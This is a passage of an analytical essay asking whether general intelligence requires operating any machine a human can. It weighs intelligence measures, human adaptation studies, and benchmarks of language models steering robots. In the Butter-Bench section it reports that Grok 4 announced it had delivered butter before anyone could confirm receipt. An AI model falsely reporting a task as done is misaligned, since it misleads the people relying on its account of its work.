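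A supporter of the hardware claim has little reason to accept these weights, because the claim is about machines that people can use, and a short description doesn't make a machine more useful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the mathematics. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Choosing one on which programs for excavators are unusually short could change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter hope that the choice won't matter much for highly intelligent machines if the reference computer is simple, but acknowledge that they have no elegant solution.

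The measure also leaves out pace, because the agent and the environment take turns. An environment that always waits for the next action is a reasonable model of an excavator at rest but not of a skidding car. A simulation could penalize the agent for each turn in which it does nothing, but the measure would still not count how long the agent takes to compute each action.

The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter suggest that a test could use randomly generated programs as environments, but such a sample would hardly ever include anything as complex as an excavator on a building site. Legg and Hutter also suspect that people might not score very highly,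 because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A system that operates human machines well could therefore have modest universal intelligence, and one with high universal intelligence could operate them badly.

### Comparing practice

Legg and Hutter ask whether an intelligent agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They say that immediate success at a difficult problem shows experience rather than intelligence. They add that eventual success may need little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. Intelligence therefore seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

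François Chollet made this efficiency his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how much the tasks required it to generalise. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

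Priors are the relevant information the system has before training, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is high if the behaviour that worked in training must change a lot to work in the test. Chollet averages over the ways training could go and over the tasks, weighting each task by the value people place on it. The formula uses a fixed set of possible inputs and outputs, which he says could be a robot's sensor and motor spaces.

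This choice of values removes the problem with Legg and Hutter's weights. Chollet rejects their aim of judging all intelligence on one absolute scale and thinks AI should be measured against human tasks and human intelligence. A supporter of the hardware claim can therefore give an excavator as much weight as a chess set.

The formula also separates the system's learning from its engineers' work. If engineers write most of an excavator controller by hand, the controller starts with high priors, which lowers its score. The score falls further because the task becomes less difficult in Chollet's sense when more of the solution is in the system from the start. He calls the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware generalization". By his classification, a robot that passed Wozniak's coffee test would show *broad* generalisation, the ability to handle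 surprises within one family of tasks. Full generality requires handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and learning to use an excavator after driving only cars comes closer to that.

According to Chollet, a fair comparison needs the same tasks, similar prior knowledge and a fixed level of skill that both systems can reach. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience. Hours of practice are a convenient but inexact measure of experience, because ten hours of driving on an empty motorway contain less new information than one hour in a busy town.

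*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) similarly describes a test that counts how many actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar interactive environment on first contact and compares the number with a human baseline. Counting actions is a reasonable way to combine time, data and risk into one measure in a game where each move is distinct. It would work less well for an excavator, where pushing a joystick for five seconds could count as one action or as hundreds. Hours are easier to compare across machines, but a tester would have to report damage separately, because a learner who takes 20 hours and overturns the excavator twice has not done better than one who takes 25 and damages nothing.

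Measuring only final skill can hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's reasoning tests, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Measuring practice on real machines would avoid that weakness, but the results could still reflect a specific aptitude for operating machines.

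### Which humans, and how soon?

"Any body a human can" could mean any platform that some human can operate, or any that a typical person could learn to operate with good teaching. The first reading includes fighter jets, church organs and surgical robots. The second is narrower, but still includes cars and forklifts.

If the broader version means mastering every platform at the same time, it requires more hardware generality than any person has. If 100 difficult machines each took 1,000 hours to learn, learning all of them would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time practice. Requiring the system to be able to learn any *one* of them on request is a weaker demand. A gifted person might come close to meeting it, though someone with the dexterity for surgery may lack the eyesight to fly a fighter jet.

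The word "can" also has at least three meanings. The system might have to succeed at once, after about as much practice as a person needs, or after engineers have collected data and retrained it. Requiring success at once would hold the system to a stricter standard than people, who take driving lessons. If retraining were unlimited, engineers could train a separate controller for each machine, and they would then be doing most of the adapting. The remaining option is to allow about as much practice as a person needs, as LeCun's example of the teenage driver suggested.

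Suppose a company connects the desk system to a drone, a car and an excavator, with the same controls and camera views a human operator would have. The system has to fly a course, drive across a town and dig a trench to a set depth. Most adults can learn to pass the first two tests, but only three in ten ever pass the third. The figures in this example are invented.

| Platform | Person's practice to pass | System's practice | System's practice ÷ person's |
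|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 10 hours | None, passes at once | 0 |
| Car | 50 hours | 40 hours | 0.8 |
| Excavator | 100 hours, for those who pass | Still failing after 400 hours | More than 4 |

The company's engineers then record expert operators, change the system's training and get it to pass the excavator test. Whether it has hardware generality, at least for these machines, depends on what "can" means and which humans the system is compared with.

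| When must it succeed? | Platforms a typical person can learn (drone and car) | Platforms some human can operate (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Fails on the car | Fails on the car and the excavator |
| With no more practice than a person | Passes | Fails on the excavator |
| After engineers retrain it | Passes | Passes |

The ratios also depend on when counting starts. If the desk system had already spent 10,000 hours in simulated traffic, including them would raise its ratio for the car from 0.8 to about 200. But the person had also spent at least 17 years judging distances, moving her own body and watching other people drive. Counting only lessons ignores this earlier experience, while counting everything treats an hour of childhood as equivalent to an hour of simulation. Reporting the hours on the new machine and listing earlier training separately is more informative.

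Copying a trained system can reduce the average learning time per machine without making the learning more efficient. If the company installed the system in 1,000 cars, its 40 hours of learning would average 2.4 minutes per car. A buyer would care about that average, but the system would still have needed 40 hours to learn.

### How quickly people adapt to new bodies

The largest test of people with an extra body part took place at the Royal Society's summer exhibition in London in 2022. In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested the Third Thumb, an extra thumb controlled with the feet, on 596 visitors aged 3 to 96. It fitted and worked for 592 of them (99.3%). The other four were children aged seven or under, one whose hand was too small and three who were too light to work the pressure sensors.

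The 592 people who attempted a task had up to a minute to get used to the Thumb and then a minute to move objects into a basket. Some picked up pegs with the Thumb alone, and others used it with their own fingers to pick up foam shapes. In total, 579 people succeeded (97.8% of those who attempted a task and 97.1% of everyone tested). The median time was 3.5 seconds per peg and 5.3 seconds per foam shape. Men and women did equally well, and so did left- and right-handed people.

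Ten of the 13 people who failed had moved objects without using the Thumb. Clode and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people couldn't control it or had misunderstood the instructions, so all ten were counted as failures. Six of the 13 were under ten years old. Children aged 11 or under did worse than older children, and among adults aged 34 and over, performance declined with age.

These are impressive results for two minutes with an unfamiliar body part, but the test was easy. Picking up a foam shape is much easier than threading a needle, and differences between people might grow with more training. The visitors had also chosen to attend a science exhibition, and the team did not record whether they had disabilities. Even so, the evidence is much better than most in this field. According to Clode and colleagues, a recent review of extra robotic body parts found a median sample of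 ten people, and the largest earlier study had 44, all aged 18 to 35.

Virtual reality lets people control bodies unlike their own. In *Homuncular Flexibility*, Won, Bailenson and Lanier (2015) argue that the homunculus, the part of the cortex that maps the body's movements and sensations, can adapt to bodies with extra limbs. Popular Science's *How To Master Your Third Arm* describes two experiments by Won, Bailenson and colleagues. In the first, 53 undergraduates popped virtual balloons by punching and kicking. Some controlled their virtual bodies normally, while others controlled their virtual arms with their feet and their virtual legs with their hands. People with normal control popped nearly 300 balloons in ten minutes, and the switched group adapted well enough to pop as many.

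In the second experiment, people picked up boxes from two rows. Those with two arms had to step forward to reach the second row, while those with three could reach it with an arm that grew from the chest and moved when they turned their wrists. According to *Embodying an avatar with a dissimilar appearance enhances insight problem solving*, people with the third arm started out worse but improved faster. Within two and a half minutes, they were collecting more boxes than the two-armed group. The task favoured them because they didn't have to step forward, so the result shows that people can quickly learn to benefit from a third arm, but not that it is as easy to use as a real one. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* describes another experiment, in which people accurately controlled a virtual tail by moving their hips.

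People can also learn to use new kinds of sensory input. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported that blind people had learned to recognise objects using a camera that sent its image to a grid of vibrating points on their backs. The grid was much coarser than an eye, so it gave them useful information but not ordinary sight. The device changed what a platform senses, while the Third Thumb and the virtual arm mainly change what it can do.

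Real vehicles take much longer to learn than these devices because a beginner's mistakes can kill someone. A teenager needs tens of hours to learn to drive, and the standard US route to a private pilot's licence requires at least 40 hours of flight time. Regulators chose that minimum, so it is only a rough guide to how fast people learn. People can therefore get some control over a simple new limb in minutes, but need days or weeks of practice to operate a demanding vehicle safely. A test that gave an AI system two minutes with an aeroplane would require more than people can do.

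### Where people fail

People run out of independent movements when they control a body with many more limbs than their own. Won and colleagues give the example of a person controlling a virtual lobster with eight arms. Two of the arms can copy the person's own, but the person has to control the other six with movements that don't disturb the first two, such as turning a wrist or bending a knee. Each added limb makes it harder to find another such movement, and the person still has to pay attention to all eight arms.

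Chollet argues that human abilities reach far beyond the conditions in which they evolved but remain specialised. Humans can climb Everest, swim across lakes and skydive, but they could not survive in most of the universe. Human thinking is also uneven. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the *longest* route. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, struggle more in three and can hardly manage four. An AI system could therefore have full hardware generality in the human sense and still be unable to operate many possible bodies, as long as people could not operate them either.

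Finally, people depend on designers to make bodies they can operate. Bailenson told Popular Science that most ordinary participants "failed miserably" when he and Jaron Lanier first gave them extra virtual arms, in work that began in 2004. Later participants succeeded, which he attributed to better motion tracking, not to greater intelligence. Before the exhibition, Clode had tested the Third Thumb on many members of the public and had made it in two sizes with adjustable straps. Manufacturers of cars and cranes also change the controls until ordinary trainees can manage them. A test would favour people if it gave them machines that engineers had spent decades adapting to human hands and feet, but forbade engineers to adapt anything for an AI system.

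## Must a general intelligence be able to operate any such body?

Few writers explicitly defend the hardware claim, but several defend premises that lead to it. Most of these premises are about learning, because nobody expects even a gifted person to operate an excavator well on the first try.

### An ordinary brain and a new robot

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, comes closest to arguing for the claim directly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that an ordinary person can sit down at a new kind of teleoperated robot, work out what the controls do and improve rapidly within a few hours, without a big research project or a new subspecies of human. He expects copies of a single future AGI design to be able to do the same.

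Byrnes thinks that a powerful enough AI will already be a good algorithm for controlling robots, so nobody will need to invent one. He contrasts this with two other expectations. Economists tend to think that people will have to invent such algorithms, and researchers who expect language models to grow into AGI think that AI systems will invent them.

His "few hours" is plausible for simple tasks, though it isn't a measurement. People can learn to pick up and place objects "within minutes" when they control a robot with a video game controller, according to a paper in *Nature* quoted in Live Science's *MIT's new AI can teach itself to control robots*. That fits the results with the Third Thumb and the virtual third arm.

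The step from there to the hardware claim assumes that an AGI matches people at learning motor control as well as other things. A system might learn law, chemistry and Portuguese as fast as a person and still be slow to learn a joystick. Byrnes, however, thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that handles vision, language, movement and science alike. If so, a system with the same kind of algorithm would learn to use a joystick the same way it learns law, and a system that could learn only law would probably be learning it in some other, narrower way.

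That premise is doubtful. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works, and the effects of damage to the cerebellum suggest that learning movements depends partly on something other than the cortex. His post also predicts what one kind of AI will be like and doesn't define AGI by its skill with robots. His example of something today's AI can't do is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Although he would be surprised by a system that did this but couldn't learn to use a joystick, his argument gives him no clear reason to deny that it was generally intelligent.

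### New bodies as new environments

Legg and Hutter's definition treats a new body as a new environment, so a system that succeeds in one body and fails in another is less intelligent by that definition than an otherwise equal system that succeeds in both. This seems right, but it shows only that the first system is *less* general. Concluding that it isn't general at all would require defining generality as success everywhere, and people don't succeed everywhere either.

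In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about how much this matters. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun used that phrase on a podcast. He said human intelligence is highly specialised and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search enough of the possible moves.

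Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he said that the brain and the large AI models that companies adapt to many uses are both approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. In theory, such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

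In these remarks neither man was discussing whether an AGI must operate robots, but both positions bear on that question. If LeCun is right, the range of machines that people can operate reflects human peculiarities, and a system that could operate them all would be humanlike without being general. If Hassabis is right, a general system could learn to control any machine that a program can control. However, allowing "enough time, memory and data" is much the same as allowing unlimited retraining, which makes the hardware claim too easy to satisfy. It also ignores speed. A Turing machine could take a year over each step, but a program controlling a falling robot must respond before the robot hits the ground.

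Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people adapt very well to the kinds of task they evolved for and poorly to many others. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and people can't echolocate as well as some animals can. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

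Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Although their paper argues against generality, this goal is more demanding than the hardware claim. People can operate cranes, for example, so the system would have to learn to operate them better than people do. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Hassabis's definition of AGI, which refers to cognitive tasks, partly because it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

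They also write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. This is a good reason not to expect one controller to be an expert at operating every machine at once. But a company could copy one general learner and let each copy specialise in a different machine. This approach is compatible with a version of the hardware claim that requires a system to be able to learn to operate any one machine on request.

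Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method works best for every problem. Chollet had used the theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that the theorem assumes all possible worlds are equally likely, while the real world is full of patterns. People could walk on the Moon, although evolution had not prepared them for it, because the Moon has much in common with the Earth.

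Machines also have regularities that a learner can use on a machine it has never met. Cranes, cars and drones all have momentum, a small push on a control usually has a small effect, and a control that worked a second ago usually still works. If every joystick did something random at each moment, no learner could do this, but people couldn't operate anything either.

### A machine that nobody has practised on

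An unfamiliar body is also useful for testing whether a system can learn, since the system may have acquired its existing skills from years of training data. Suppose testers build a small vehicle with five levers and randomly assign each lever's function on the morning of the test. No system could have memorised the assignments, so one that drives the vehicle round a course by the afternoon has learned something that day. Goldfeder and colleagues read Wozniak's coffee test similarly, as a reminder that human intelligence adapts well to unseen environments.

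This is a good practical reason to test AI systems on new machines, but it does not show that general intelligence requires operating them. As with the evidence claim, tests without a machine, such as an unfamiliar video game or an invented language, could serve too. The vehicle adds noise, delay and mistakes that nobody can undo, which matter a lot for using the system on a building site but much less for finding out whether it can reason.

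The vehicle is partly familiar to a farmer who has driven tractors, and to a system whose training included recordings from thousands of robots. Testers should therefore report how much a machine differs from those in the system's training data, as well as whether that data included it.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" contains the best-known argument that minds are fitted to bodies. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, and asks whether it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He says a human brain has hardcoded assumptions that it has hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck, and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these assumptions to begin controlling even a human body. In his view, human intelligence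 is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replies that the brain could have such assumptions and still be able to revise them. He compares the part of the brain that controls movement, the motor cortex, to a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

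(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

The motor cortex might be like a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%, and so could never adjust to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. It would also begin at 73%, because (72 + 1) ÷ (98 + 2) = 0.73, but it could learn. If the next 1,000 flips included 70 heads, its prediction would fall to about 13%, and after 10,000 flips at the same rate it would be below 8%. A learner without the head start would reach about 7% within the first 1,000 flips.

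If the brain is like the second rule, it could learn to operate the octopus body, but slowly. Yudkowsky calls this an empirical question and doesn't answer it. The experiments with extra virtual arms suggest some flexibility, but the participants were adults who used their own limbs to control the new ones, so the results can't show how a newborn brain would cope with an octopus's nerves.

His other reply is more relevant here. He expects that people controlling an octopus-like robot from a console would do better through deliberate learning than the motor cortex would alone, since people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes although their ancestors had neither. The hardware claim covers only bodies that humans can operate, and people operate nearly all of them from outside, using levers, pedals and screens. A brain's failure to control an octopus it was wired directly into would therefore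 not contradict the claim.

People can use so many machines because they operate them with bodies they have already learned to control. A driver began learning to control her body before birth, and she uses her hands to turn the steering wheel. An AI system has no such link to the car unless engineers supply one, either by building a humanoid robot that can hold the wheel or by connecting the system directly to the steering.

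Makers of humanoid robots are betting on the first option. Brooks, who is wary of the hype, quotes the head of the robot company Figure as saying that the alternative is millions of types of robot, each with its own task. A humanoid could reach the controls of existing machines more easily, but it would still have to learn how each machine responds to them, including how early to centre an excavator's joystick so that the heavy arm stops over the trench. A company that wants its robot to operate other machines therefore still needs hardware generality, even if the robot has a humanlike body.

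### Reflexes and delay

People ride a bicycle without reasoning through each correction. IEEE Spectrum's *This MIT Robot Wants to Use Your Reflexes to Walk and Balance* describes Little HERMES, a two-legged robot that uses a human operator's reflexes in a similar way. When the robot steps on debris and begins to tip, the operator feels the same instability and reacts instinctively, relying little on her general knowledge. The system sends her reaction back to the robot, which helps it stay upright.

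Learning to move is also partly separate from conscious memory. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, improved from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised. If fast control and deliberate thought are separate to this extent, a machine could have one without the other. On this view, a machine might need an extra control system, rather than more intelligence, to meet the hardware claim.

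Delay makes the problem easy to see. Treat a standing robot as a weight at the top of a light rod that is free to tip. If it starts at rest with a small tilt θ₀ and nobody corrects it, the tilt after t seconds is approximately

θ = θ₀ × cosh(t ÷ τ), with τ = √(L ÷ g)

where L is the height of the weight, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. For a weight one metre up, τ is 0.32 seconds. A tilt of a tenth of a degree barely changes in 0.2 seconds, which is about as fast as a person can react to something she sees. After two seconds it has grown to about 26 degrees. A system that took two seconds to choose each command could understand balance perfectly and the robot would still fall over.

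A supporter of the hardware claim can reply that both the reflexes and the reasoning belong to the person the system is meant to match. The two also work together in learning, as when a new driver tells herself which pedal to press and after some weeks no longer has to. But the supporter still has to say what is allowed between the reasoning system and the machine. People fly a camera drone with a small computer keeping it level, so it would be unfair to deny an AI system the same help.

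In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola of MIT expects researchers to test many language models this year as "puppeteers" of robots. He describes models that run in the cloud, are not tuned to any one kind of robot, and might control a car as easily as a factory arm. He says dedicated controllers still do much better, and that slow thinking and slow internet connections limit the models. Such a model might be able to dig a trench, because an excavator can stop between movements, but fail to balance a robot on one wheel. It might manage both if a fast lower-level program handled the balancing.

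### When the body does the controlling

Some of what looks like control happens in the body itself. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Gravity provides the energy, the legs swing like pendulums, and their length, weight and curved feet keep the steps regular. If you change the weight of the legs too much, the machine falls over. Similarly, a soft fingertip takes the shape of a strawberry without a command for each part of its surface.

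Engineers often design a controller and its body together, which makes it harder to separate the controller's skill from the quality of the body. *Physical AI* lists hardware-software codesign among its field's main methods. Someone might conclude that hardware generality can't be a property of an intelligence, because a skill that depends on a particular body can't be separated from that body.

That goes too far, because we can compare an AI system with a person operating the same whole machine, just as we can with a person using the same gripper. The person should operate the excavator remotely, because in the cab she could feel the machine through the seat and the AI system couldn't. The point about mechanics works better as an objection to judging a system from a video of one robot.

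### If the system builds the controller

The desk system might be too slow to steer a drone but able to write a program, or train a small neural network, that steers one. Yudkowsky ends his discussion of the octopus with a similar case, in which people use Keras, Chollet's machine-learning software, to work out how to control the arms. In Byrnes's view, an AI that has to do research before it can use a robot falls short of people, who simply learn to use it.

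An engineer who can't fly might still build an autopilot. Most people would say that she can get an aeroplane flown, but would hesitate to say that she can fly. One reason is that many autopilots hand control back to the pilot when something unusual happens, and the engineer couldn't take over. Another is that developing an autopilot usually takes a team much longer than it takes one person to learn to fly.

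Neither reason has to apply to the desk system. It could stay connected, watch how its controller performs and rewrite it when conditions change, although it would still be too slow to rescue a falling drone. It might also finish the controller in an afternoon. Human learning also involves something like delegation. A driver who no longer thinks about the pedals has trained a fast process in her brain to handle them, and people still say that she is driving. If that counts as her skill, a controller that the desk system trained and supervises seems to count as the system's skill too.

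The test still needs some limits, because otherwise the system could pass by hiring a pilot. It also shouldn't be able to pass by installing a controller that somebody else had already made for the same machine, since the skill would be theirs. General tools such as Keras seem fair, because engineers don't invent their own programming languages before they build an autopilot. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* uses the phrase "community of knowledge" to describe how even simple parts of human life depend on what other people have worked out.

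Testers also need a rule for training in simulation. A controller might practise for 100,000 simulated hours overnight and then need only five hours on the real excavator. If the desk system wrote the simulator, the simulator contains only what the system already knew or had learned from the real machine, so the five hours are the best measure of its new experience. If the company's engineers supplied an accurate simulator of that excavator, they did part of the system's learning for it, and testers should report that help.

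### Three difficult cases

The table applies three versions of the hardware claim to a person who never learned to drive, a desk-bound AI that trains robot controllers, and a controller that runs every robot but can't hold a conversation. "Human practice" means about as much practice as a person would need.

| Case | Must operate every such machine now | Must learn to steer any one of them with human practice | Must get any one of them under control with human practice, building a controller if necessary |
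|---|---|---|---|
| Person who never learned to drive | Fails | Passes, if she could learn | Passes, if she could learn |
| Desk-bound AI that trains controllers | Fails | Fails if it is too slow to steer | Passes, if it needs no help from engineers |
| Controller that cannot converse | Passes | Passes only if it can learn new machines | Passes only if it can learn new machines |

The person who never learned to drive has general intelligence, so the version that requires a system to operate everything now is wrong. The other two versions concern only her capacity to learn.

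Whether the desk-bound AI passes can depend on whether it may delegate. If it must send each steering command itself, a few seconds of delay disqualify it, however well it understands the machine, but it can pass if it is allowed to build a controller. Allowing the controller is fairer, because that rule judges what the system can achieve without outside help and doesn't require its fast and slow processes to be the same program.

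The controller that can't converse has the opposite problem. A partial example is the MIT system in the Live Science article, which teaches itself to control robots using a single camera. It relies on a "Jacobian field". A Jacobian is a table of numbers, J, that converts a small change in the commands, Δu, into the resulting small movement, Δx:

Δx ≈ J × Δu

Learning J for any machine would help a system move that machine, but not work out why a customer wants the trench moved two metres to the left. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that people usually treat systems that succeed only in a narrow range of tasks as "narrow AI", even when they excel at those tasks. This controller could operate any machine but do only a narrow range of tasks with it. It shows that hardware generality isn't enough for general intelligence, though this doesn't refute the hardware claim,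 which is only that hardware generality is necessary.

Even the most lenient version in the table is too strict as a condition for having general intelligence at all. Someone with severe damage to the cerebellum who also can't design a controller may fail it without having lost her general intelligence. Still, a system that can learn to control an unfamiliar machine with about as much practice as a person needs, either by steering it or by building a controller without outside help, is more general than an otherwise equal system that can't. If AGI means matching *everything* that people can learn to do, that ability is also a requirement, and the desk system would have to demonstrate it on machines that its makers hadn't prepared it for.

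## How well do today's AI systems operate robots?

If the desk system's makers connected it to a robot tomorrow, it would probably operate the robot about as well at first as today's language models do. Those models can steer a robot dog through simple navigation tasks and write software that makes a drone follow a person. They do much worse when they have to control a robot's joints directly.

Engineers can build a system that operates many kinds of robots in two ways. They can connect a general language model to a robot, or they can use cross-embodiment learning, which trains one controller on data from many different robots so that skills carry over between them.

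### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in everyday jobs, tried the first route in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). It put six language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and told them to deliver butter around an office. The robot, built on a base from the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, had a camera, a laser range finder and a tray, but no arms.

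At each step, the model looked at the latest images, reasoned in words and chose one command. It could tell the robot to drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on a map, take a photograph, wait or message someone. The robot's own software turned the wheels and planned paths around obstacles.

Sharrock and colleagues deliberately chose such a simple robot so they could test a language model's planning alone. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind pair the planning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into arm and hand movements, but a robot without arms doesn't need one.

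| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Say which package probably holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left her desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until she confirms that she has the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
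| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | – | 95% |

For comparison, three people steered the robot from a computer in the same way as a model would, as Andon Labs explains in *LLM robots can't pass butter*. They didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand, and they used controls that Andon Labs had designed for models. They still scored 95 per cent, so the robot itself can't be the main cause of the models' failures.

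The ranking of the models is less certain because each model made only 30 attempts, five at each task. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of them (40 per cent), and Claude Opus 4.1, in second place, succeeded in 11 (37 per cent).

The models made both social and spatial mistakes. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. Models trying to reach the kitchen chose points in a straight line towards it, ignoring the walls, and Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60 per cent on that task to luck. Models also headed for the stairs until someone told them that the robot had wheels. Even then, one model approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge.

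A few of the failures are debatable. Claude tentatively identified the right bag, but then turned to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. This counted as a failure, although checking is often better than guessing. The low scores for waiting may partly reflect an awkward messaging system, since even people scored only 67 per cent on that task.

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which has extra training in reasoning about physical scenes, averaged 27 per cent. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training didn't help. But they didn't know which Gemini model Google had started from, and the speed of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 suggests that it was smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training may therefore have improved a weaker model.

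### The controls matter as much as the model

All six models date from 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study for Anthropic, reports results for newer models, mostly on simulated robots. Anthropic makes Claude, so it was partly evaluating its own product. The robots included an arm, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. This setup is close to Isola's idea of language models as puppeteers.

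Berman and colleagues also varied how a model controlled the robot. It might set forces or movements one step at a time, write a program to set them, train a small neural network by trial and error, or send commands to a controller that someone else had already trained.

| Body and task | What the model controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing up | Forces, or a program that set them | No model succeeded |
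| Four-legged robot, balancing | A program that set forces | The best models managed nearly two seconds |
| Arm, kitchen tasks | Each movement of the gripper | 0 to 5.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Four-legged robot, 11 navigation tasks | Speed and direction, through a trained walking controller | Best composite score 54 out of 100 |
| Arm, the same kitchen tasks | A VLA whose movements it could accept, edit or replace | Far better than moving the gripper directly |

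The last row makes the models look more helpful than they were, because every model did worse with the VLA than the VLA did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overrode the VLA too often. Supervision helped on three new tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them. So a language model can help a trained controller with tasks it can't do alone, but can also make it worse at tasks it already does well.

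Small changes to the information a model received could greatly affect its performance. When Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the gripper camera's image, its success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. A compass reading helped every model they tested on navigation. Depth maps, which contain much more information, made little difference. Apparently the models needed help locating objects and working out which way they were facing more than they needed extra images.

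The models learned from practice, at least over short periods. Newer models generally outperformed older ones after failed attempts, not on the first try. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run on a task that required planning every movement through an L-shaped hallway before setting off. On a harder course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier record during the kitchen tasks, only one model got significantly worse. These results give little sign that the models build up experience as a learner driver does over weeks of lessons.

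Grok 4.1 Fast sent the real Go2 charging at a glass door that reflected its target, and someone had to stop the robot. Every model the team tried failed to guide the robot by sight through one lap of an office hallway. A first-time visitor could walk that lap, and could probably also steer the robot through it by remote control.

### Writing the robot's software

A model that is bad at steering a robot directly may still be good at writing software to steer it. Anthropic first studied this with people in charge. *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each a robot dog that had to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

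The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where contradictory advice online led the other team to discard the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, which is too little to estimate precisely how much Claude helped. Anthropic's staff were also unusually familiar with Claude.

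At that time Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested whether a newer model could. The researchers plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into the robot. They only entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands and its moves to the next task. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes on the four programming tasks that both human teams finished, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the same tasks over three trials.

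That large difference measures how fast the model could get unfamiliar equipment working and write code for it, not how well it could control a body. The robot could already walk. Opus 4.7 got it behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring the ball all the way back. After some practice, people using the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball back, because they saw each small error and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the full task, so it was possible with that robot.

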